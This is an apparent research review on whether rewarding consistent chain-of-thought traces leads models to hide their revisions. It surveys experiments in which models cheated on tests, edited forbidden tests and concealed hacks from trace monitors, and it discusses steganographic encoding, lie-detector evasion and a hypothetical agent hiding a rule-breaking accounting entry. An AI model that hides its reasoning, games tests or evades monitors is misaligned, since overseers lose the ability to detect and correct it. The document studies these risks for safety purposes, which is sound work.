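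In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their traces, but this ability then improved abruptly. Astra's system card, the safety document released with it, reports tests of such control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

Astra can also do a good deal without any trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, for Astra to complete it half the time without a trace. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Correcting a unit mistake like the one in the ten-step trace would probably take a person much less time than that, so a model like Astra could make and correct such a mistake before writing anything.

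Models still leave evidence of their reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI's tests included mathematical side tasks that Astra had to solve without alerting a monitor. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics, with access to both Astra's trace and its actions, always detected the work. Astra apparently can't yet disguise a long calculation as ordinary text. For now, silent revision is most plausible on problems that a model could solve without a trace, and much less plausible where it needs the text to work out that it was wrong.

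OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's trace. If so, a model can write out less of its reasoning simply because it has become more capable, without any consistency reward. A developer who adds such a reward to a new model and then finds fewer revisions than in the old one can't assume the reward was responsible. The proper comparison is with a model that differs only in the reward. The trend also seems to extend beyond one company. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in tests of leading systems by Britain's AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

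### Which explanation fits?

Visible revisions can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes, uses fewer empty phrases, revises silently or commits to an answer early. Fewer mistakes probably explain little of the difference between the two Mellum runs. Both runs rewarded correct answers, so the model should have needed fewer corrections in both as it improved. The penalty gave the model no new information about how to avoid errors, although it did make the reward for avoiding them slightly higher than the reward for correcting them.

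The best-supported explanation is that the penalty removes empty phrases. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues removed large amounts of checking with little or no loss of accuracy, and the Mellum sample consists mostly of checks that change nothing. This explanation covers the typical "wait", but not necessarily the rare one that introduces a real correction, and the Mellum penalty applied equally to both.

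Early commitment is plausible for Mellum but unproven. The model uses only 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it probably has little ability to reconsider hard problems without writing out its reasoning. If its much shorter responses contain fewer real corrections, some of its answers should have become worse, most likely on problems where its first answer is usually wrong. Average accuracy could easily hide this drop. The loss of accuracy in the heavily compressed models that Liu and colleagues examined could be a sign of early commitment too, but those models had also shortened their working.

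No result from these training methods demonstrates silent revision. The evidence for it concerns models' ability to reason without writing, which has grown quickly. If a penalty removes written corrections, a small model may stop reconsidering, while a larger one may still reconsider without writing it down. Experiments on small models could therefore underestimate the risk to oversight and overestimate the loss of accuracy.

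None of this work trains a reasoning model to avoid contradictions and then looks for unwritten changes of answer, but much of what that experiment would require already exists. Researchers could take two runs that differ only in the penalty, as the Mellum runs apparently do, and add "Final Answer" at successive points in each response, as Wei and colleagues do to find their cuts. Comparing the resulting answers with the text would show whether the penalized model had stopped changing its mind or had only stopped mentioning it. JetBrains has released the model it trained with the penalty, but its list of releases doesn't include the one trained without it, so outside researchers would probably have to train that one themselves.

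## What happened when training penalized other things in the trace?

The decisive experiment on contradictions is missing, but researchers have run similar ones on cheating. They gave a model a way to earn its reward by cheating, penalized text that revealed it, and checked separately whether the cheating continued. It did, and the traces mentioned it less. Whether the same would happen to changes of mind depends mainly on what a model gains by changing its mind and whether it can do so without writing the change in its trace.

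### A penalty for planning to cheat

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They were training an advanced model on programming tasks and used a weaker one, GPT-4o, to monitor it for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Two hacks had spread to nearly all the training tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the traces, but only 60% when it saw just the model's actions and outputs.

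Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward for a less advanced model. In each task, the model received a small codebase in which some tests failed, and it earned a reward for making all the tests pass. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they undid the edits. This let them measure this kind of cheating without reading the trace.

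One experiment compared two training runs. In the first, the reward depended only on the tests. The model cheated increasingly during training, and it described its plans so openly that a monitor that read only the trace caught almost every case. In the second, the model was also penalized for triggering that monitor. It produced more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first model, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

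Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to screen finished attempts, letting each model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalized model's accepted solutions rose quickly, while the unpenalized model's rate stayed low. A developer could in principle stop training before that point, but recognizing it requires a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the monitor. Baker and colleagues had one because they built the tasks around a hack that a program could detect.

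The hacks were simple, and the monitor in this experiment had no access to the model's actions. They would have been much harder to hide from a monitor that could check the edits to the tests. Baker and colleagues expect more complex hacks to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, at least for now, so their result is strongest for behavior that needs little written reasoning.

They conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, in return for traces that training hasn't pushed to look good. They also qualify the older argument that process supervision makes reasoning more interpretable. Putting a trace monitor into the reward is a form of process supervision, and here it made the traces less informative. They leave open whether developers could safely supervise only part of a trace. *Large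 language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models under this kind of pressure can learn to keep the penalized reasoning in the trace but encode it.

### Penalties that reached the trace by accident

Google found a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

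| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the text | Down by a relative 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up by a relative 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty, rather than further training, caused the decline.

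Hacking terms fell by more than half, so counting them alone would have suggested a similar fall in hacking. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so the number that the model openly mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The large drop in hacking terms seems to come partly from traces that still mentioned the hack but used fewer such words. Counts of "wait" could mislead in the same way.

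Google's model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, while the monitor in OpenAI's experiment caught almost none. The strength of the penalty, the length of training or the kind of hack could explain the difference. We also can't tell whether hacking would have increased even more without the penalty, since the quoted comparison covers only how often the model mentioned it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

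Smaller amounts of accidental training pressure on traces have had no obvious effect. OpenAI discovered that some of the language models grading its recent models during reinforcement learning could read the traces of the models they graded. This happened in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. (Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, whose traces were visible in 8% of training episodes.) OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores those graders gave, and its general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

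Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this analysis. Its author estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces, for instance to sound more confident. Nearly all of them affected more samples than the accident did, yet the traces didn't change substantially. A consistency reward is closer to pressure to sound confident than to pressure to hide a hack, so this is evidence that a little pressure doesn't remove the doubts from a trace. But a developer who adopts a consistency reward would normally apply it to every attempt and keep training until the traces did change.

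Redwood Research's main reservation is that training may change different properties of a trace at different speeds, so an average score can miss the disappearance of something rare. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those attempts. It could stop mentioning the goal without any change in its monitorability score. The same concern applies to revisions, because backtracking was very rare in DeepSeek-R1's traces on easy questions, and a general score might barely change if it disappeared.

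### A penalty on the answer alone

Baker and colleagues warned that training could affect the trace even if developers graded only the final answer, because the same model writes both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) later showed that this happens in simple settings.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word also became less frequent in its trace, and in one run it disappeared. Because this was only a change of vocabulary, the researchers also built a task that the model couldn't solve honestly. The program that checked its answer expected a wrong number, so the model could succeed only by tampering with the program or reading the number from it.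 When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the trace too, but the model kept reading the number from a variable with that name and succeeded as often as before.

The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a language model that judged whether the output revealed the cheating. They gave the judge only the output during training, but when they later applied it to the traces, it detected less evidence of cheating there too.

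The follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes two routes from the answer to the trace:

- A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize the habit to everything it writes, including the trace. This happens because the same parameters produce both.
- The answer depends on the trace that comes before it, and a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely. Training rewards the whole attempt, so it also reinforces the trace that led to the good answer.

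The paper proposes a remedy for each route. For the first, one model writes the trace and another writes the answer, so penalizing the answer doesn't change the model that reasons. For the second, the developer removes the part of the training update that reinforces a trace for leading to a safe-looking answer, but keeps the part that reinforces it for helping to solve the task.

In a task similar to the one with the checking program, the two remedies together eliminated the effect and kept the reward high. They worked less well when the model answered questions with the help of a hint. The answer that counted as correct was random, so the model could reliably get it only from the hint. Penalizing mentions of the hint in the answer made the trace mention it much less often, even though the model still used it. Both remedies together restored the mentions but reduced the training reward almost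 to zero. Each remedy alone kept the hint visible in the trace and reduced the reward less.

A third task is harder to interpret and resembles the problem of missing revisions. The model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it lost reward for writing the expanded derivative in its answer. The expanded form then disappeared from the trace as well. But the instructions included examples of a method that doesn't need the expanded form, so the model may have changed methods. The missing text alone isn't enough to tell whether it did or only stopped writing the expanded form down. In the task with the hint, the researchers could tell because they knew the model needed the hint.

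Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several caveats in the comments on the original note. The hack was easy and needed little or no reasoning. The model trained on a single task, so it could learn habits specific to that task, and it had to cheat every time to earn any reward. The judge read the model's explanation of its action with the action removed, which is about as close as a grader of outputs can get to grading the reasoning. Shah also noted that concealment reduced performance. The judge's measure of visible cheating in the traces fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the success rate fell by 11 percentage points.

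One of the researchers replied with the results of a run four times as long. Visible cheating fell further, to 0.05, and the success rate was 87%, up from an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the penalty may lower the success rate less with more training. Tomek Korbak, lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expected the effect to be weaker in larger models and in those with more reasoning training. The researchers have shown that a penalty on answers can affect traces, but experiments on models this small provide little evidence of how often this happens in commercial ones.

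### Would rewarding a confident answer thin out the trace?

Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer final answers that are confident and free of contradictions. Someone who asks for a length wants the length, not an account of how the model first confused feet with metres. Rewarding such answers is milder than rewarding consistency in the trace, but the effect could still reach the trace by both routes.

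Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, and eight of the traces contain an open correction. A grader that is given only the final answers adds a small bonus for those that are confident and consistent. All eight attempts without a correction earn the bonus, as do six of those with one. The other two end in an explanation that mixes up the old and new figures, so they don't earn it. Under GRPO, the 14 attempts with the bonus have an advantage of about +0.38, and the two without it have −2.65. The average advantage is therefore −0.38 for attempts with a correction and +0.38 for the rest. Training would make corrections less likely, even without the grader being given the traces.

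This pressure might not last, because the model could learn to write a clean answer after a messy trace, which is what the developer wants. Once corrected and uncorrected traces led to equally clean answers, the bonus would favor neither. The other route has no such limit, because a model that learns a confident tone might use it everywhere. However, OpenAI's experiments with confident-sounding traces suggest that a small amount of pressure isn't enough to change that tone, even when it applies directly to the trace.

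The risk comes from grading how the answer sounds, not whether it is right. No experiment on spillover appears to have rewarded confidence or consistency, so the effect of such a reward on corrections is still a prediction.

### Concealment can arise without a penalty, and training can partly reverse it

Even when the reward depends only on the task and nobody penalizes the trace, the trace can stop revealing that a model is exploiting a loophole. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found this in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, where they trained models on tasks with built-in loopholes. In one, a model wrote a program and could see two tests but not a third. Code that worked only for the two visible tests could earn the full reward. In another, any negative number earned as much as the right answer to a difficult mathematics problem.

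This didn't happen in Google's comparison run, but it might with a consistency reward, which is another reason to compare runs with and without that reward.

Anwar and colleagues counter the problem with a second reward, which measures how much a trace reveals about the output that follows it. Leaving out an adjustment for length, it is

log *p*(output | prompt, its own trace) − log of the average of *p*(output | prompt, trace) over all traces in the group

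Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces that made the model's actual output much more probable than the other traces did. A trace that describes an honest solution should score badly if a hack follows, because the hack is hard to predict from that trace. They report that this reward prevented concealment even when they also trained the model against a monitor.

Bakker and Anwar later applied a version of it to a model that had already learned to hide its hacks. A monitor that read only the trace caught 1.4% of the hacks before this training and 37.4% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer traces explain little of the improvement. When they rewarded a model only for writing more, its traces were about as long, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its hacks. Training can restore some of the lost information, though most hacks still went undetected.

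The same reward would do much less for a hidden change of mind. Suppose half of the traces in a group clearly lead to A and half to B. A trace that leads to A makes A nearly certain, while the average probability of A over the group is about 50%, so the trace scores log 2, or about 0.69. The ten-step trace gets roughly this score with or without the admission in step 6, because both versions clearly lead to A by the end.

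The theory behind the reward has the same limit. It covers properties that an observer could determine from the prompt and the output, such as whether a program cheats, but not whether the model changed its mind before answering A. This also makes silent revision harder to detect than a hidden hack. The researchers who studied hacking could run the finished program against the original tests, but an answer of A looks the same whatever happened before it. To detect silent revision, researchers would have to use probes or make the model answer early.

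### When hiding a revision would pay

Hiding the hacks worked because hidden hacks still earned reward. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly 20% of the time, while cheating always passes the tests. A monitor catches 95% of open cheating and 5% of hidden cheating, and a flagged attempt earns nothing. The average rewards are then 0.20 for honest work, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.95 for hidden cheating. The penalty removes the incentive to cheat openly, but hidden cheating still earns by far the most reward.

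Baum (2026) makes the argument more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. If breaking a rule has a higher expected reward than following it, even after penalties, training can teach a model to treat the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that similar incentives can favor motivated reasoning even when no reward applies to the trace itself.

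A change of mind earns reward less reliably. It increases reward only if it makes a right answer more likely, and writing the correction may be part of what improves the answer. If a consistency reward deducts a fixed amount for a written correction, hiding the correction increases reward only when the deduction is larger than the gain in accuracy from writing it. The table uses invented figures for problems on which the model's first idea is wrong. The larger deduction, 0.9, is what a flagged trace loses under Luo and colleagues' weights, assuming the judge ignores withdrawals.

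| Problem | How the model reconsiders | Accuracy | Reward with a deduction of 0.05 | Reward with a deduction of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slip | In writing | 95% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Simple slip | Silently | 93% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Long calculation | In writing | 80% | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Long calculation | Silently | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The analogy with hacking holds for the simple slip. The model can fix the mistake almost as well without writing out the correction, so even the small deduction gives silent correction a higher reward, and accuracy hardly changes. For the long calculation, the model needs the text. With the small deduction, it still gets more reward by correcting itself openly, so the analogy fails. With the large deduction, training favors silence, but accuracy falls by 60 percentage points. Most of the successful revisions would then be gone, so this would no longer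 be the kind of concealment seen with hacking.

The misreading in the ten-step trace is probably closer to the simple slip, and more mistakes will resemble that slip as models get better at reasoning without writing. The hacking experiments also give a reason not to rely too heavily on a model's need to write out its reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that writing down a plan to skip the tests makes skipping them more likely, so the text probably helped the model cheat. But the penalized model still cheated without stating the plan, at least when the hack was simple.

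Other differences weaken the analogy. If a model drops only the second thoughts that confirm its existing answer, it hasn't hidden a change of mind. A consistency reward can also avoid conflicting with honesty. If the judge accepts traces that withdraw an earlier claim, the model has no reason to hide the withdrawal. A penalty on hacking can't make the same exception for admissions, because the monitor relies on them to detect hacking.

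If the judge penalizes revisions, the results for hacking may understate the harm. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalty reduced cheating, which was a benefit, but also hid much of the cheating that remained. With a penalty on revisions, both effects would be harmful, because the model would correct fewer of its mistakes and a monitor would see fewer of the corrections it still made.

The accuracy gains Luo and colleagues got from a consistency reward do not rule out silent revision. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalized model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalized one throughout training, even while it was hiding its hacks.

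## What does oversight gain or lose from smoother traces?

If a consistency reward removes revisions from reasoning traces, how much oversight loses depends on what a monitor would have learned from those revisions. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. Revisions can help a monitor detect all three, but smoother traces may be easier to check.

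### What a monitor learns from a correction

In the ten-step trace, the admission in step 6 shows a monitor where the reasoning went wrong, which reading the model rejected, and why. The monitor can check the units in the problem and confirm the correction in seconds. If the model revised silently, a monitor that doubted the answer would have to recheck everything. Corrections also reveal weaknesses that accuracy scores miss. A model that often misreads units but always corrects itself would score perfectly, and a developer would learn of the habit only from the traces.

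Revisions also help a reviewer decide which traces to check. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the reviewer has time to check 20 traces. If late reversals appear in 12 of the wrong traces and 8 of the right ones, checking those 20 finds 12 errors. If a reward removed the reversals but not the errors, the reviewer would have to choose traces at random and find about 4 errors.

### An agent that considers a forbidden shortcut

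Suppose a company has an agent reconcile its accounts, and two totals differ by $312. The agent could search for a missing invoice or add an entry that makes the totals match, which its instructions forbid without approval. In its trace, the agent considers adding the entry, notes the rule, and then either declines or goes ahead.

| What the agent does | What the full trace suggests | What the final course alone suggests |
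|---|---|---|
| Declines and finds the invoice | It considered the shortcut, and the rule probably stopped it | It may never have considered the shortcut |
| Adds the entry | It broke the rule knowingly | It may have missed or misunderstood the rule |

If the agent declines, the developer can see from the full trace that this situation makes the shortcut attractive, and can then test whether the agent still declines when the rule is less prominent or the search takes longer. If the agent adds the entry, the trace helps the developer choose a remedy. Clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that missed the rule, but not for one that ignored it. This kind of evidence is useful in Anthropic's investigations of recent incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

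The trace matters even more if the agent labels the entry "rounding difference", because the action then looks like ordinary bookkeeping. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

Training that discourages such notes also makes their absence less informative. Suppose the agent knows the rule in half of the cases where it breaks it, and mentions the rule in 90% of the cases where it knows it. If the agent breaks the rule and the trace doesn't mention it, the chance that the agent knew is 9%. If training cut the 90% to 20%, that chance would rise to 44%, and the monitor would learn little from a missing note.

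A consistency reward could have this effect, because the most incriminating version of the trace is also the least consistent. In it, the agent writes that it must not add the entry and then adds it. A judge that looks for logical faults might well flag this, and a check that thoughts match actions, like the one in *FrameThinker*, could reduce the reward to zero. The agent could avoid the penalty by not adding the entry, which would be a real improvement. It could also add the entry and leave the rule against it out of the trace, or argue that the rule doesn't cover small sums. The consistency reward then works much like a penalty on admitting misconduct, so the experiments in which models learned to hide their cheating are a closer guide here than for a mistake about units.

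### Are cleaner traces easier to check?

There are good reasons to want traces that wander less. A monitor has to read through each reconsideration, including the many that change nothing, and contradictions that the model never retracts are defects. The monitor is often a smaller, cheaper model than the one it oversees, so it may lose track of an argument that the larger model could follow.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) find little support for the idea that short, direct traces are easier for weaker models to use, although they cite earlier work in which wordy traces made weak models worse at oversight. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law-school admissions tests. They took traces that led to right answers, cut them at many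 points, and had two small models continue from each cut. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy over all these cuts.

The table compares the four models that backtracked least with the four whose traces helped the small models most. Each figure is a rank among the 12 models, where 1 means the least backtracking, the shortest traces or the most help.

| Model | Least backtracking | Shortest traces | Most help to weaker models |
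|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Magistral-Small | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 12 | 9 | 4 |

The two groups don't overlap, but backtracking is probably not what made the second group's traces useful. Across all 12 models, the rankings imply that usefulness has a correlation of only about 0.3 with backtracking, compared with about 0.8 with trace length. OpenReasoning-32B backtracked less than most of the models and still ranked second for usefulness. More likely, longer traces help because they spell out steps that a stronger model could skip. But length alone doesn't explain the results, since the ranking stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it.

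They also tested whether weak monitors could tell right traces from wrong ones. In some traces, a larger model had planted a wrong answer midway and carried it through to the end, without words such as "error" that would give it away. Other traces contained the models' own mistakes. The scores below are for mathematics and balance missed errors against false alarms, with 1 as the maximum:

| Source of the traces | Planted errors | The model's own errors |
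|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its mistakes were much harder for a weak monitor to judge. On the science questions, the link between transfer utility and successful monitoring disappeared after adjusting for length, perhaps because the small monitors lacked the necessary knowledge. No humans read the traces, and all these results are correlations across models, so they can't show what would happen if a developer removed only the corrections from one model's traces.

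The study found almost no correlation between a process reward model's scores and transfer utility, which suggests that step-by-step grading won't make traces more legible by itself. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Developers can sometimes get this benefit by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer and performs equally well, though the smaller model takes more computing power to run.

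A consistency reward could help weaker readers if it led a model to resolve its contradictions and write out the steps in between. It would probably hurt them if the model learned to avoid contradictions by writing less.

### Do people trust an answer more when they see no doubt?

Readers might trust an answer too much when its trace shows no doubt. Models' stated confidence does little to correct this, since it was almost as high for wrong traces as for right ones in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. No study of human readers appears to have compared traces with and without their corrections, but two related experiments offer some evidence.

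In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none.

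Readers evidently treated these unretracted contradictions as a warning. If a reward removed the contradiction but left the wrong answer, readers would lose that warning. However, there were only three of these explanations, they may have differed from the others in other ways, and they were ordinary explanations rather than reasoning traces. Because all three accompanied wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether people would unfairly distrust a right answer that the model reached by openly correcting itself.

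Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did use real traces. They recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
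|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for full traces, which increased acceptance of right answers but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument fits their conclusion better, because it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

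Summaries are the closest thing in the experiment to smoother traces, and leading developers usually show them to users instead of full traces. People who saw summaries judged slightly less accurately than those who saw full traces, but the gap was only about eight judgments in 200 and could easily be chance. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers less often, but that difference could also easily be chance.

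When people found a full trace helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A confusing trace may therefore prompt useful suspicion, and tidying it up could remove that suspicion without improving the answer. But people chose these ratings themselves, and R1 may write more confusing traces when it is wrong.

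More visible doubt isn't always better. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which highlighting uncertain words, or withholding direct answers, reduced excessive reliance on AI. But these measures often took people more time and didn't consistently help them rely on the right answers. Visible doubt is most useful when it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

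In the study by Palod and colleagues, R1 answered first, and a different model then wrote the arguments for and against. A product could therefore warn users about weaknesses in an answer even if the trace contained no doubts. Such a warning might be enough for someone deciding whether to accept the answer, but a monitor couldn't use it to learn what the first model had considered before acting.

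### Is a mild consistency reward covered by the warnings?

Korbak and colleagues' warning about training that shapes a trace directly covers rewards for self-consistent traces. Their examples include rewards for shorter reasoning, valid steps and a particular style. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model, but they don't rule such rewards out. If a model's monitorability fell, a developer might return to an earlier version, or accept a small loss in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment. A few extra points of accuracy, like those Luo and colleagues gained from their consistency reward, would not count as such an improvement on their own.

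The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly leaves open the possibility that process supervision will be the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor.

Other warnings differ on whether a mild reward is acceptable. OpenAI advises developers to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on traces. A small reward weight doesn't ensure weak pressure, because GRPO can magnify even a tiny bonus. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's advice with approval but proposes a stricter rule, that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method that produced it. This rule would exclude every consistency reward that depends on the trace, however mild, but would allow majority voting on final answers.

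A different standard applies when a developer uses traces to argue that a model is safe. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a two-part safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't do anything catastrophic without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous reasoning in the trace. The trace doesn't have to be complete, so a silent correction from metres to feet wouldn't weaken the argument.

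A consistency reward could still undermine either part. If it taught a model to reason more without writing, the model might become able to do dangerous things that previously required a trace. If it discouraged the model from mentioning rules it was about to break, the monitor would have less to detect. Schulz also describes a version of the argument in which developers search traces for signs of bad intentions before releasing a model. Finding no such signs would be weaker evidence that the model lacks bad intentions if training had discouraged it from writing down plans it later abandoned.

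Schulz discusses penalizing steps that don't follow logically from earlier ones, which is similar enough to a consistency reward that the benefit and risk he describes apply to both. He lists the penalty among the techniques that might keep traces readable, because it discourages a model from drifting into a private language or forms of reasoning that people can't follow. But he warns that it could also encourage the model to hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

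### Training against a monitor, or testing with it

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect measures of good behavior. It cites Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who points out that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure. He considers it an empirical question which measures are safe to use. For the opposing view, the essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

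Some evidence suggests that the effect of training against a detector depends on the detector's quality. In an experiment by the research organization FAR, models trained against a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, or with other changes to the training, the models could end up lying less than 25% of the time. A judge that can't tell a withdrawn statement from an unretracted contradiction is a weak detector of bad reasoning, so a model could learn to satisfy it without reasoning better.

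The essay also describes a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divide rewards for traces into three kinds by how they relate to the reward for the final output. They predict that a reward that conflicts with the output reward will make the trace harder to monitor, an "orthogonal" one will have no effect, and an "aligned" one will make the trace easier to monitor. Their experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards make traces harder to monitor. The essay's author suggests that rewarding traces for being easy to read may be approximately orthogonal.

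A consistency reward can belong to more than one of these categories, depending on the problem. If the model's first idea is right, a reward for avoiding contradictions need not conflict with the reward for a right answer. If the first idea is wrong and the model needs to write out its reasoning to correct it, the two rewards conflict unless the judge lets the model withdraw earlier claims. The same small bonus could therefore be harmless on most problems but reduce monitorability where a change of mind matters most.

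Another argument in the essay is that a good score on a measure is weaker evidence about a model once a developer has trained the model to satisfy that measure. This applies even if the reward improves the reasoning. Matt MacDermott illustrates it with a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Suppose nine in ten of a developer's training methods produce misaligned models. If the developer discards every model that fails the test, half of the remaining models will be aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass, and the test is easy to evade, only about one in ten will be aligned.

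A developer who counts contradictions only to compare finished models can still treat a high count as a warning. Rewarding their absence during training removes much of that warning, both for the developer and for people who read the traces. The developer would then need another measure that is not used in training.

### Reading internal activity instead

One candidate is the model's internal activity. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has become more concerned that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written trace. The team has had some success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

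OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is probes of internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

A probe might detect a silent revision, but it wouldn't show why the leading answer had changed. In the accounting example, a probe for rule-breaking might detect a violation without revealing that the agent had persuaded itself that small sums didn't count. Researchers also have to decide in advance what a probe should look for, whereas a written trace can show a monitor something nobody thought to search for.

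Developers could also train models to be easier to oversee. *Loss of oversight*, which discusses a May 2026 report from the AI Security Institute, notes that most such methods are at an early stage. Many of the experts consulted thought that, with enough effort, these methods could become central to oversight as models rely less on writing. They disagreed about whether the training would still work once a model was in use.

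A simpler option is to question the model afterwards. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they also see the reasoning a model writes in response to follow-up questions. A monitor could ask the accounting agent whether it had considered any other way to make the totals match. But if training had taught the agent to keep abandoned plans out of its traces, it might leave them out of its follow-up reasoning too.

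## Can consistency be rewarded without punishing revision?

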